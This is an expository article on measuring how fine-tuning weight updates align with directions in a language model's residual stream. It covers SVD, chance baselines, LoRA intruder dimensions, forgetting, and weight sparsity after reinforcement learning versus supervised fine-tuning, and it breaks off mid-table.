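# How Fine-Tuning Weight Updates Relate to Directions in the Base Model's Residual Stream

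## What a weight update is and how its direction is measured

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text to produce a base model. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material so that it follows instructions or reasons better. Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices. The change in each one is also a matrix, which anyone with both versions of the model can compute by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights.

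The simplest measure of a weight update is its size, but two updates of equal size can affect a model quite differently because they can act in different directions. An update is a matrix that changes the output for some inputs and not others, and shifts that output in particular directions. A growing line of research therefore compares the directions of fine-tuning updates with directions the base model already has. This comparison requires a coordinate system shared by the whole model and an estimate of how much agreement to expect by chance.

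### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the transformer keeps a running vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

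Every layer works in the same d-dimensional space, so one can compare a direction that layer 3 writes with a direction that layer 20 reads. The individual coordinates have no meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles, so the studies measure updates against sets of reference directions instead of looking at which coordinates changed.

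Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions: the query and key matrices produce the scores that settle how much one position draws on another, the value matrix extracts what to carry over, and the attention output matrix adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works at each position separately. Its input matrix maps the stream into a wider hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts there, and the down projection maps the result back. With the convention y = Wx, rows belong to the input and columns to the output:

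| Matrix | Maps from | Maps to | Where the residual-stream directions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | residual stream | internal space of an attention head | input side (rows) |
| MLP input (gate and up projections in many models) | residual stream | MLP hidden layer | input side (rows) |
| Attention output | internal space of the heads | residual stream | output side (columns) |
| MLP down projection | MLP hidden layer | residual stream | output side (columns) |

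The top two rows hold the read matrices, and the bottom two hold the write matrices. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) divide the read matrices into "direct reads" (query and key) and "internal reads" (value and MLP input). They use the term "internal reads" because what these matrices extract returns to the stream only through an output matrix.

Real transformers also normalise the stream before each read. Elhage and colleagues show that, apart from one division by a scalar, this step is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the neighbouring weights. A read matrix therefore acts on a rescaled copy of the stream. Comparing the matrix's rows with directions from elsewhere introduces some distortion unless one first folds in the learned scaling factors.

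### The update and where it comes from

For a single matrix, the weight update is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight update as the sum of all the training steps. If W is the original matrix and ΔW is the update, the fine-tuned matrix maps any input x to Wx + ΔWx, so one can picture the update as a second matrix whose output is added to the original matrix's output.

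That picture holds for one matrix at a time. In an MLP, the updates to the input matrix W₁ and the down projection W₂ interact. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) defines the "fine-tuning effect" as the difference between the fine-tuned and the base output for the same input. Write m for the hidden activations of the base MLP and m′ for those of the fine-tuned one. The effect then separates into

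$$W_2(m' - m) + \Delta W_2\, m'.$$

The left term comes only from the read side. It reflects changes in how strongly each column of the old write matrix contributes, so a layer's output can change even if none of its write directions do. The right term is what the update to the write matrix adds. In a whole model, the layer's inputs also change because earlier layers have changed. The directions of ΔW describe how the weights moved, but the effect on behaviour has to be measured separately.

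Several kinds of training produce these updates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in example responses, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers, and a program rewards those that pass an automatic check. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write the RLVR objective as the expected reward minus an optional penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

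LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the form of the update, and developers can combine it with any of these objectives. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the base matrix and learns the update as a product BA of two thin matrices. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is much smaller than the dimensions of the full matrix, so ΔW can have at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so the update does too.

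The subtraction can mislead in two ways. Post-training often runs in stages, so the difference between a DPO model and its base model may mostly reflect the SFT stage in between. Ruscio and Thompson therefore also subtract the SFT model from the DPO model. The second problem is rounding. Developers usually release weights in bf16, which keeps 8 significant bits per number. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, notes that rounding to this format adds a small noise matrix to every ΔW that researchers compute from released models.

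### Finding and comparing directions

The standard way to extract directions from a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The vᵢ are input directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and the uᵢ are output directions with the same properties. An input along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. The singular values are in decreasing order. The studies variously decompose the base matrix, the fine-tuned matrix and the update, so the meaning of "top singular vector" depends on which matrix was decomposed.

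The sum of the squared entries of a matrix, its squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F, equals the sum of the squared singular values. Altaf calls this quantity energy, and the share of direction i is σᵢ² divided by the total. (One divided by the top share is the stable rank, a common measure of how few directions dominate an update.)

Two properties of singular vectors complicate comparisons. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so Yu and colleagues take absolute values when they compare singular vectors. A bigger problem is that when two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change to the matrix can mix their vectors freely. Comparing the vectors one by one will then show a large rotation, even though the plane they span has hardly moved.

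For two single directions a and r, the usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, r) = \frac{a^\top r}{\|a\|\,\|r\|},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To compare a vector with several reference directions at once, take k of them, at right angles and of length one, as the columns of a matrix R. The matrix Π = RRᵀ then projects onto the subspace they span: it keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. For a whole update, Ruscio and Thompson compute the share of energy inside the subspace as

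$$f = \frac{\|\Pi\,\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}\ \text{(write matrices)}, \qquad f = \frac{\|\Delta W\,\Pi\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}\ \text{(read matrices)}.$$

The projection always acts on the residual-stream side, hence the two forms.

Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already chosen. If R and S are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of RᵀS. Zhu and colleagues use principal angles to measure how far the leading singular subspace of a matrix rotates during fine-tuning. Ruscio and Thompson combine them into one overlap score, the mean squared cosine, which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Principal angles give the weakest direction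 in each subspace the same weight as the strongest. An energy share weights the update's directions by their strength, so it is the better measure of how much of an update the reference directions cover.

### A small example by hand

Take a space of three dimensions and the simplest possible update, the product of one column and one row:

$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 6 & 6\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 4 & 8 & 8\end{pmatrix}.$$

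For any input x, the update outputs b(aᵀx), which is b scaled by how much of x lies along a. If x = (1, 0, 0), then aᵀx is 1 and the update adds (3, 0, 4). If x = (2, −1, 0), which is at right angles to a, the update adds nothing. The update therefore detects the direction a in its input and can only write along b.

The vector a has length 3 and b has length 5. The only nonzero singular value is the product of these lengths, 15, and the energy is 15² = 225, which equals the sum of the nine squared entries.

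The reference direction in this example is r = (0, 0, 1). On the output side, the part of the update along r is its bottom row, (4, 8, 8), with energy 144. Its share of the total energy is 144/225, or 64 percent, which is the square of 0.8, the cosine between b and r. On the input side, the part along r is the right-hand column, (6, 0, 8), with energy 100. Its share is 44 percent, the square of 2/3, the cosine between a and r. The share therefore depends on which side is measured. In a real transformer, only one side of each matrix lies in the residual stream, which is the a side for a read matrix and the b side for a write matrix.

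When an update has many directions, its share along r is the average of the squared cosines between r and the update's singular vectors on that side, weighted by their squared singular values.

Training also adds up products of this kind. For a matrix that receives the activation vector aₜ at token t, the gradient is the sum of δₜaₜᵀ over tokens, where δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Ruscio and Thompson build their analysis on this identity, which implies that the input side of a gradient can contain only linear combinations of activations the matrix has received. This holds less strictly for a finished update, because common optimisers rescale individual entries and weight decay adds a component along the existing weights.

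### What agreement looks like by chance

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the value a random direction would give. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1. In a random vector, no component tends to be larger than the others, so each square is 1/d on average, and the expected share in a subspace of k dimensions is k/d. The *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) give this result in general form. With 50 reference directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the expected share is 50/4096, or about 1.2 percent. In the three-dimensional example, the chance level for one direction is 33 percent, so the 64 percent on the output side is less than twice chance.

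The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) derives that it behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √d. The lemma in *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows that the angle between two random directions is close to 90 degrees, with a spread of about 1/√d radians. For d = 4,096, the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the spread in angle is about 0.9 degrees.

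In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical value for random directions and would almost never occur by chance in a single comparison. Yet its square is 0.01, so the reference direction accounts for only 1 percent of the update's energy. The ratio to chance is evidence about whether something pulled the update towards the reference, while the share of energy measures how much of the update the reference accounts for. Ruscio and Thompson divide this share by k/d, the share expected by chance, and call the result the relative subspace fraction. They warn that a value of 2 in this setting is still only 2.4 percent of the energy.

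Searching many directions for the best match raises the cosine expected by chance. The best match between one random direction and 4,096 others should have a cosine of around 0.06, about four times the typical value for one pair. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out how such extreme angles behave. How far a random update falls from the 50/4096 level also depends on the number of directions in it. A rank-one update can easily land 20 percent above or below that level, whereas an update with hundreds of comparably strong directions lands almost exactly on it because the fluctuations average out.

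A result above chance is also weak evidence that an update reflects the purpose of its training. Chance describes a direction with no structure, and training of any kind leaves structure. Altaf makes this point about measures of rank, where exceeding the noise level is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to directions too.

### Four kinds of reference directions

The easiest reference directions to obtain are the singular vectors of the base weights, since computing them requires only the weights and every matrix has them on both its input and output sides. Comparing an update with these vectors can show whether it strengthens a mapping that was already strong or adds one that was weak or absent. Whether the model uses that mapping also depends on its inputs. A matrix may respond strongly to an input direction that rarely occurs in real text, and decomposing the weights doesn't show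 how often a direction occurs. The decomposition also doesn't identify what each singular vector represents.

Principal activation directions, the few directions along which a layer's input vectors vary most, fill part of that gap. Researchers find them by running text through the model and recording what the layer receives. A read update that falls inside the subspace they span acts on the part of the input that contains most of the variation. The directions depend on the text, the layer and whether the activations come from the base or the fine-tuned model. Ruscio and Thompson use the base model on Wikipedia text by default and test the alternatives. A rare signal with a large effect on behaviour may lie outside the leading directions, so variance is an imperfect measure of importance. Input-side gradients are combinations of activations, so we should expect read updates to agree somewhat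 with the activation directions whatever the training was for.

Unembedding directions are the natural references for write matrices. The leading input-side singular vectors of the unembedding are the residual stream directions that change the logits most, and they span the prediction subspace. A write update with a large share in this subspace directly affects the model's predictions. A small share is harder to interpret because later layers transform what earlier layers write, so an update in the middle of the network can have a large effect on the output even if it lies outside this subspace. The singular vectors are also ranked by their effect on logits across the whole vocabulary, so a direction that affects only a few tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, may not be among the leading ones.

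Behaviour directions are the only ones that start from something a user would recognise. They are usually computed as a difference of means. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, takes one set of prompts that elicits an unwanted behaviour and another for comparison, averages the residual stream at the last prompt token over each set, and uses the difference between the averages to find the direction. Ruscio and Thompson instead take the main directions of the difference between the aligned and the base model's final-layer activations. If an update aligns with a behaviour direction, that is some evidence that it affects the behaviour. The evidence is weaker if the two sets of prompts also differ in topic or tone, because the direction then mixes those differences with the behaviour. If the direction is computed from the fine-tuned model, the comparison is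 also circular, because the update helped to create the difference it is measured against.

Editing the weights can directly test whether a behaviour depends on a behaviour direction v. If v has length one, replacing a write matrix W with W − vvᵀW stops the matrix from writing along v. This edit is a rank-one update baᵀ, with b = −v and a = Wᵀv. *Thomson* uses a more elaborate version to suppress the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour disappears after the edit and the model's other abilities stay intact, that is good evidence that the behaviour depended on v. The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning produced the behaviour by moving the weights along v.

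## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared with the base weights' singular vectors

### The amplification factor

In the paper that introduced LoRA, Hu and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons of this kind, asking whether a LoRA update mainly strengthens the directions in which the base matrix is already strong. They trained LoRA updates for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, and examined one query matrix, in layer 48 of 96. They computed the norm ‖UᵀWV‖_F to measure how strongly the base matrix W already maps the update's r input directions (the columns of V) to its r output directions (the columns of U). For comparison, they repeated the calculation with W's own top r singular directions and with random ones.

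| | r = 4 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖UᵀWV‖ along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| ‖UᵀWV‖ along W's own top directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| ‖UᵀWV‖ along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Norm of the update, ‖ΔW‖ | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Norm of the base matrix, ‖W‖ | 61.95 | 61.95 |

The random figures are as expected. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so keeping four random directions on each side should leave about 4/12,288 of W's norm, or 0.02. At rank 4, W is 16 times stronger along the update's directions than along random ones, so the update is related to W. But the update's directions hold only about 0.003 percent of W's energy, while W's own top four hold 12 percent. Hu and colleagues conclude that the update amplifies directions that W contains but does not emphasise.

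"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" also defines an amplification factor, ‖ΔW‖/‖UᵀWV‖, which is about 21.5 at rank 4. This factor is easy to misread because it grows as the base matrix gets weaker along the update's directions. A random rank-4 update of the same size would have a factor of about 6.91/0.02, or 345, although it would amplify nothing in particular. The evidence for amplification is therefore that the learned update's factor is about 16 times smaller than the random update's. Even this difference doesn't fully establish amplification, because ‖UᵀWV‖ also counts cases where W maps one of the update's inputs to the output that the update pairs with a different input.

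At rank 64 the factor is only about 2. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the task depends mainly on a few directions and that the extra ones need little amplification. The comparison between ranks is rough, since the value of ‖UᵀWV‖ expected by chance grows in proportion to r. The appendix also compares the update's top four directions with the top 10 percent of W's. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap barely exceeds 0.2, against 0.1 expected by chance, so the update slightly favours W's strong directions but lies mostly outside them.

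### Intruder dimensions

The LoRA paper decomposes the update. One can also decompose the fine-tuned matrix and check whether its strongest singular vectors are the ones the base matrix had. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, do this and find that LoRA often adds strong singular vectors that resemble none of the old ones. They call these intruder dimensions. If yⱼ is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix and the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the base matrix, yⱼ is an intruder when

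$$\max_i |\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \varepsilon$$

for a chosen threshold ε. (The printed definition omits the absolute value, but the arbitrary sign of singular vectors makes it necessary.)

The detection procedure decomposes the base and fine-tuned weight matrices and takes the k left singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values, usually the top 10. It computes the cosine between each of these and every left singular vector of the base matrix, and counts the vector as an intruder if every cosine is below the threshold ε. It then adds up the counts over all the matrices in the model. Because the procedure checks every base vector, it doesn't count a vector as an intruder merely because its rank has changed.

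Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on six tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. The two methods reached similar accuracy. The team also analysed existing versions of two larger Meta models, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions and LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code or mathematics.

With LoRA, RoBERTa consistently had intruders at ranks up to 16, even with strict thresholds, and LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to at least 256. Intruders became rarer at high ranks, and the rank-2048 mathematics model had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the top 10 singular vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, where a vector can count as an intruder despite fairly closely resembling one of the base model's.

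LoRA and full fine-tuning differ less further down the spectrum. Shuttleworth and colleagues found very similar numbers of intruder dimensions with both methods when they examined larger shares of the code models' singular vectors. They suggest that code differs so much from ordinary text that even full fine-tuning has to change the weights more.

The number of intruders also depends on training settings. LoRA multiplies its learned product BA by α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses. With α = 2r, high-rank RoBERTa models had few or no intruders, but with α fixed at 8, models of every rank had them. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders. The number fell sharply when the researchers froze A with equal singular values and trained only B, so intruders seem to arise partly because multiplying two trained matrices concentrates the update in a few directions.

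A simple model shows why concentration matters. If one adds λvvᵀ to a weight matrix, where v is a random unit vector and λ is larger than the matrix's top singular value, the sum will have a strong singular vector close to v. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, turn this idea into a prediction for each layer. They treat the strongest part of the update as a single component with random directions, and use the base matrix's singular values to calculate the strength θ̄ at which that component should emerge as a separate singular vector. Multiplying the whole update by

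$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\sigma_1(\Delta W)}$$

should then be just enough to create an intruder. If s* is below 1, the layer should already have one.

They tested this on 18 trained LoRA updates in seven models, scaling each update up and down and recording the strength at which the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured strength in 82 percent of layers. Xie and Alanwar point out that assigning every layer the median measured threshold for its update does about as well, at 83 percent. But the median doesn't distinguish the layers at risk, whereas the prediction ranked a layer with an intruder above one without in about 89 percent of comparisons. Intruders tended to appear at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, so trained updates don't behave exactly like random ones.

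The theory also explains the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that none comes near the threshold in any layer. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa models, the effective rank of the full update, an estimate of how many directions it uses, was above 400.

### Whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting

Fine-tuned models often get worse at things the base model could do. Shuttleworth and colleagues measure this forgetting mainly as the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining. When they trained RoBERTa with LoRA at several learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task.

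A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting, so they also changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σᵢ and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, and set

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table gives some of the results as percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model.

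| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Test accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions (QQP) | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −33.2 |
| RoBERTa, entailment (MNLI) | 1 | 0.5 | −2.7 | −13.7 |
| RoBERTa, entailment (MNLI) | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7 | −13.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics (MetaMath) | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics (MetaMath) | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0 | −46.5 |

Weakening the intruders slightly reduced forgetting considerably, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. Weakening them a lot could hurt that performance substantially, especially at low ranks, where each direction holds more of what the model learned. So intruders contribute to the new task, but they are often stronger than it requires.

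As a control, the researchers weakened a neighbouring singular vector inherited from the base model. This increased forgetting, so the benefit of weakening an intruder doesn't come from weakening just any strong component. But the control doesn't rule out that shrinking some other part of the update by the same amount might have helped as much, because shrinking an intruder also moves the weights back towards the base model. Xie and Alanwar compared interventions of equal norm and found that layers predicted to be above the intruder threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. This is fairly strong evidence that concentrated updates are especially damaging.

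Intruders cannot fully explain forgetting, however. In their main comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA at equal task accuracy, even though it produced almost no intruders among the strongest singular vectors. But when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, intruders accumulated with each task, and the LoRA models, particularly those of low rank, forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model.

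### What any small update does to singular vectors

Studies of full fine-tuning mostly report how far the base singular vectors rotate and how much the singular values change. To interpret these reports, we need to know what a small update with no particular purpose would do. It helps to write the update in the base matrix's own singular directions, as Eᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ. For a sufficiently small update, the singular value σᵢ changes by Eᵢᵢ, and the j-th left singular vector picks up a component along each other old vector uᵢ equal to

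$$\frac{\sigma_j E_{ij} + \sigma_i E_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_i^2}.$$

For the right singular vectors, Eᵢⱼ and Eⱼᵢ change places.

Only the diagonal entries Eᵢᵢ affect the singular values. In a d × d matrix, a random update has 1/d of its energy on the diagonal, and nearly all the rest rotates the singular vectors. We should therefore expect the singular values to stay almost the same and the singular vectors to account for most of the change, whatever the training was for.

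The denominator also shows why singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable. Take a matrix with 1.001 and 0.999 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The output for any input of length one changes by 0.01, or about 1 percent, but the singular vectors turn by 42 degrees. When σᵢ and σⱼ are nearly equal, the two formulas become the same, so the left and right vectors turn together.

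Real weight matrices seem vulnerable to this problem. Wedin's theorem bounds the rotation of a singular subspace using the size of the update divided by the gap between singular values. Xie and Alanwar had hoped to use such a bound, but on the spectra of real language models it was too loose to rule out any amount of rotation. This means we can't assume the vectors are stable, but it doesn't prove that they rotate a lot.

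### How full fine-tuning changes the base singular vectors

He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with a reasoning model trained on long worked solutions from a larger model. They found that in both post-trained models, post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor across layers and matrices, and rotated each matrix's left and right singular vectors in nearly the same way. They interpret the shared rotation as the place where post-training stores the meaning of what the model has learned.

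Both regularities look much like the effects of a generic small update. A scaling factor close to 1 means the singular values have hardly changed, and shared rotation occurs among singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal. He and Cao compared the base model with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data, and found no uniform scaling. But this comparison doesn't show what a random update as small as the fine-tuning update would do. Adding random noise of that size to the base weights would be a better control.

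In every reasoning model they examined, the attention output matrix had larger scaling factors than the other matrices. This is harder to explain as the effect of a small random update, which gives no obvious reason for one type of matrix to stand out. However, the models also differ in their training data and settings, so the pattern could have a cause other than learning to reason.

Yu and colleagues measured how much full fine-tuning changes individual singular vectors in language and vision models. The leading vectors stayed close to their original directions, while vectors with smaller singular values and vectors in deeper layers moved more. The main reason seems to be that the updates were small. The leading vector moved less when the update's top singular value was smaller relative to the base matrix's. In a few cases the update was about as strong as the base matrix, but the leading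 vector still moved little because the update pointed in almost the same direction. This suggests that full fine-tuning sometimes strengthens a direction that is already dominant, unlike the LoRA update in GPT-3.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the preserved vectors matter. In BERT, a small language model, they replaced the fine-tuned singular vectors with the originals and kept the fine-tuned singular values. Performance on two language tasks hardly changed, whereas random replacements damaged it badly. Exchanging the top 30 vectors between models trained on different tasks also did little harm. These results show that the tasks share the leading vectors and depend on them, but not where the task-specific learning is, because the exchange left hundreds of other singular vectors in each matrix unchanged.

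Their fine-tuning method freezes all the singular vectors and trains only a k × k block that recombines the top k of them. It performs competitively on a standard set of language tasks with 0.2 percent of the parameters. Since the block can mix the top k directions freely, this is evidence that the subspace they span is sufficient for those tasks, but it doesn't show whether the individual vectors within it have any special role.

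Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) report nearly the opposite in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*. After full fine-tuning of LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions, the top singular vectors were almost at right angles to the original ones, while the lower ones had barely changed. They conclude that fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a few dominant directions.

Si and colleagues compared only singular vectors with the same rank. If fine-tuning strengthened the 30th direction until it became the strongest, the old first direction would become second, the old second would become third, and so on. The cosines for ranks 1 to 30 would all be zero even though every direction had survived, and all the lower ranks would still match perfectly. Si and colleagues found this pattern, and they also found that fine-tuning increased the top singular values. *VeFA* (2025) points out that reordering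 lowers these cosines without any loss of knowledge, and it recommends comparing subspaces. Without searching for the best match at any rank, we can't tell whether the top directions are new or only reordered.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, use rotation to explain why fine-tuned models generalise worse. They trained two models on a card game about combining four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, and the generalisation test changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. Llama-3.2-11B reached 17.5 percent on the changed rules early in supervised fine-tuning and fell to 9.0 percent by the end. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B fell less, from 19.7 to 17.1 percent, and recovered almost all of the loss.

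The singular values changed by no more than about 0.005 throughout, so Jin and colleagues attribute both the loss and the recovery of generalisation to rotation of the singular vectors. But the formulas above imply that almost any small update would leave the singular values nearly unchanged. Their measurements also count against the amount of rotation as an explanation, because the principal-angle curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning coincide, although supervised fine-tuning reduced generalisation and reinforcement learning restored it. The curves rise smoothly from about 25 or 30 degrees to nearly 90, but this doesn't show that the leading vectors moved least, because principal angles are by definition listed from smallest to largest, whichever vectors moved.

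The better evidence comes from restoring the original singular vectors. Doing this for the top 20 percent of singular values, or in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80 percent of performance on the changed rules. This gives some idea of where the damage is. But if the singular values have hardly changed, restoring the vectors largely restores the old weights, so the recovery doesn't show that rotation is a special mechanism.

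### Whether a new singular vector is a new feature

An intruder dimension may be a mixture of old singular vectors rather than a new feature, meaning a property of the text that the fine-tuned model represents and the base model didn't. Singular vectors with similar singular values are unstable, so a small weight update can mix them. This is only a limited explanation, because at least five old vectors have to mix before the best match can fall below a cosine threshold of 0.5. If only two mix equally, each result still has a cosine of 0.71 with both of them. Mixing five is unlikely among the few strongest singular vectors if their values are well separated, but easier further down, where values are often close together. Some of the lower-ranking intruders in the fully fine-tuned code models may therefore be mixtures of old directions.

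The left singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the whole output space, so even a genuine intruder is a linear combination of the base matrix's singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that such a combination can have a cosine as low as 1/√n with each of the n old vectors, which is no more than two random directions typically have.

Whether an intruder appears depends on the strength of the update as well as its direction. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, scaling up an update without changing its direction was enough to create one. With rank-256 updates at their normal strength, 91 percent of layers in the Mistral model had intruders, while none did in OLMo-2. Differences in the base matrices and the strength of the updates are a more natural explanation for this gap than Mistral learning new features in almost every layer and OLMo-2 learning none.

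Shuttleworth and colleagues examine left singular vectors, which for a query or key matrix lie in an attention head's internal space rather than in the residual stream. The axes of that space are partly arbitrary. In RoBERTa, rotating a head's query and key outputs together would change the left singular vectors of both matrices without changing any attention score. A new output direction in one of these matrices therefore has no clear meaning on its own.

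A large singular value doesn't show that the model uses an intruder either, because real inputs may have almost no component along its input direction vᵢ. In the scaling experiments, weakening the intruders changes the loss on real text, so they do affect the model there. But loss and accuracy are averages over many inputs. Identifying an intruder as a feature would require finding which inputs have a large component along vᵢ and testing whether removing the intruder changes a specific behaviour.

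## Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared with the base weights' strongest directions

Supervised fine-tuning seems to change far more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning does, though both can bring a model to similar scores. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 percent of parameters unchanged, while reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5 to 96 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86 percent of the base model's parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

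It is surprising that such expensive training, with such large gains, changes so few weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues argue that this is a side effect of where the changes go. On their account, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) moves the weights away from the base model's strongest singular directions, or "off the principals", while supervised fine-tuning moves them along those directions. Only their evidence about singular directions bears directly on this claim. The rest concerns individual matrix entries.

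### How bf16 storage hides small changes

bf16 has 8 significant bits, so it has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts on one of them rounds back to it unless an update moves it by more than half that spacing, or about 0.00006.

Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, adds each update to that copy, and rounds the result to bf16 to run the model. With Adam, the standard optimiser, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.000001 in their own runs. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00006 before its bf16 value changes, which takes about 60 updates in the same direction. One of their runs made 1,280 updates. If these had pushed a weight up and down at random, it would typically have ended about 0.000036 from where it started.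 That is too little to change the bf16 value of a 0.02 weight, but more than enough for a 0.005 weight, which needs to move by only about 0.000015. Rounding can therefore hide most changes to large weights and few changes to small ones, even if training moves them all equally.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect in five models from three families. About 99 percent of the parameters received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. They identify the learning rate as the main factor. Zhu and colleagues also found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. So if a parameter is unchanged in a released model, training usually did update it, but by too little to change its bf16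 value.

The way of counting matters too. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, this tolerance is wider than the bf16 spacing, so it misses real changes and overstates the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues instead call a weight w unchanged if its new value ŵ satisfies

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3}\max(|w|, |\hat w|).$$

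Different bf16 values always differ by more than this, so the test effectively checks whether the two stored values are identical. It gives lower figures for reinforcement learning, but RLVR still leaves 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
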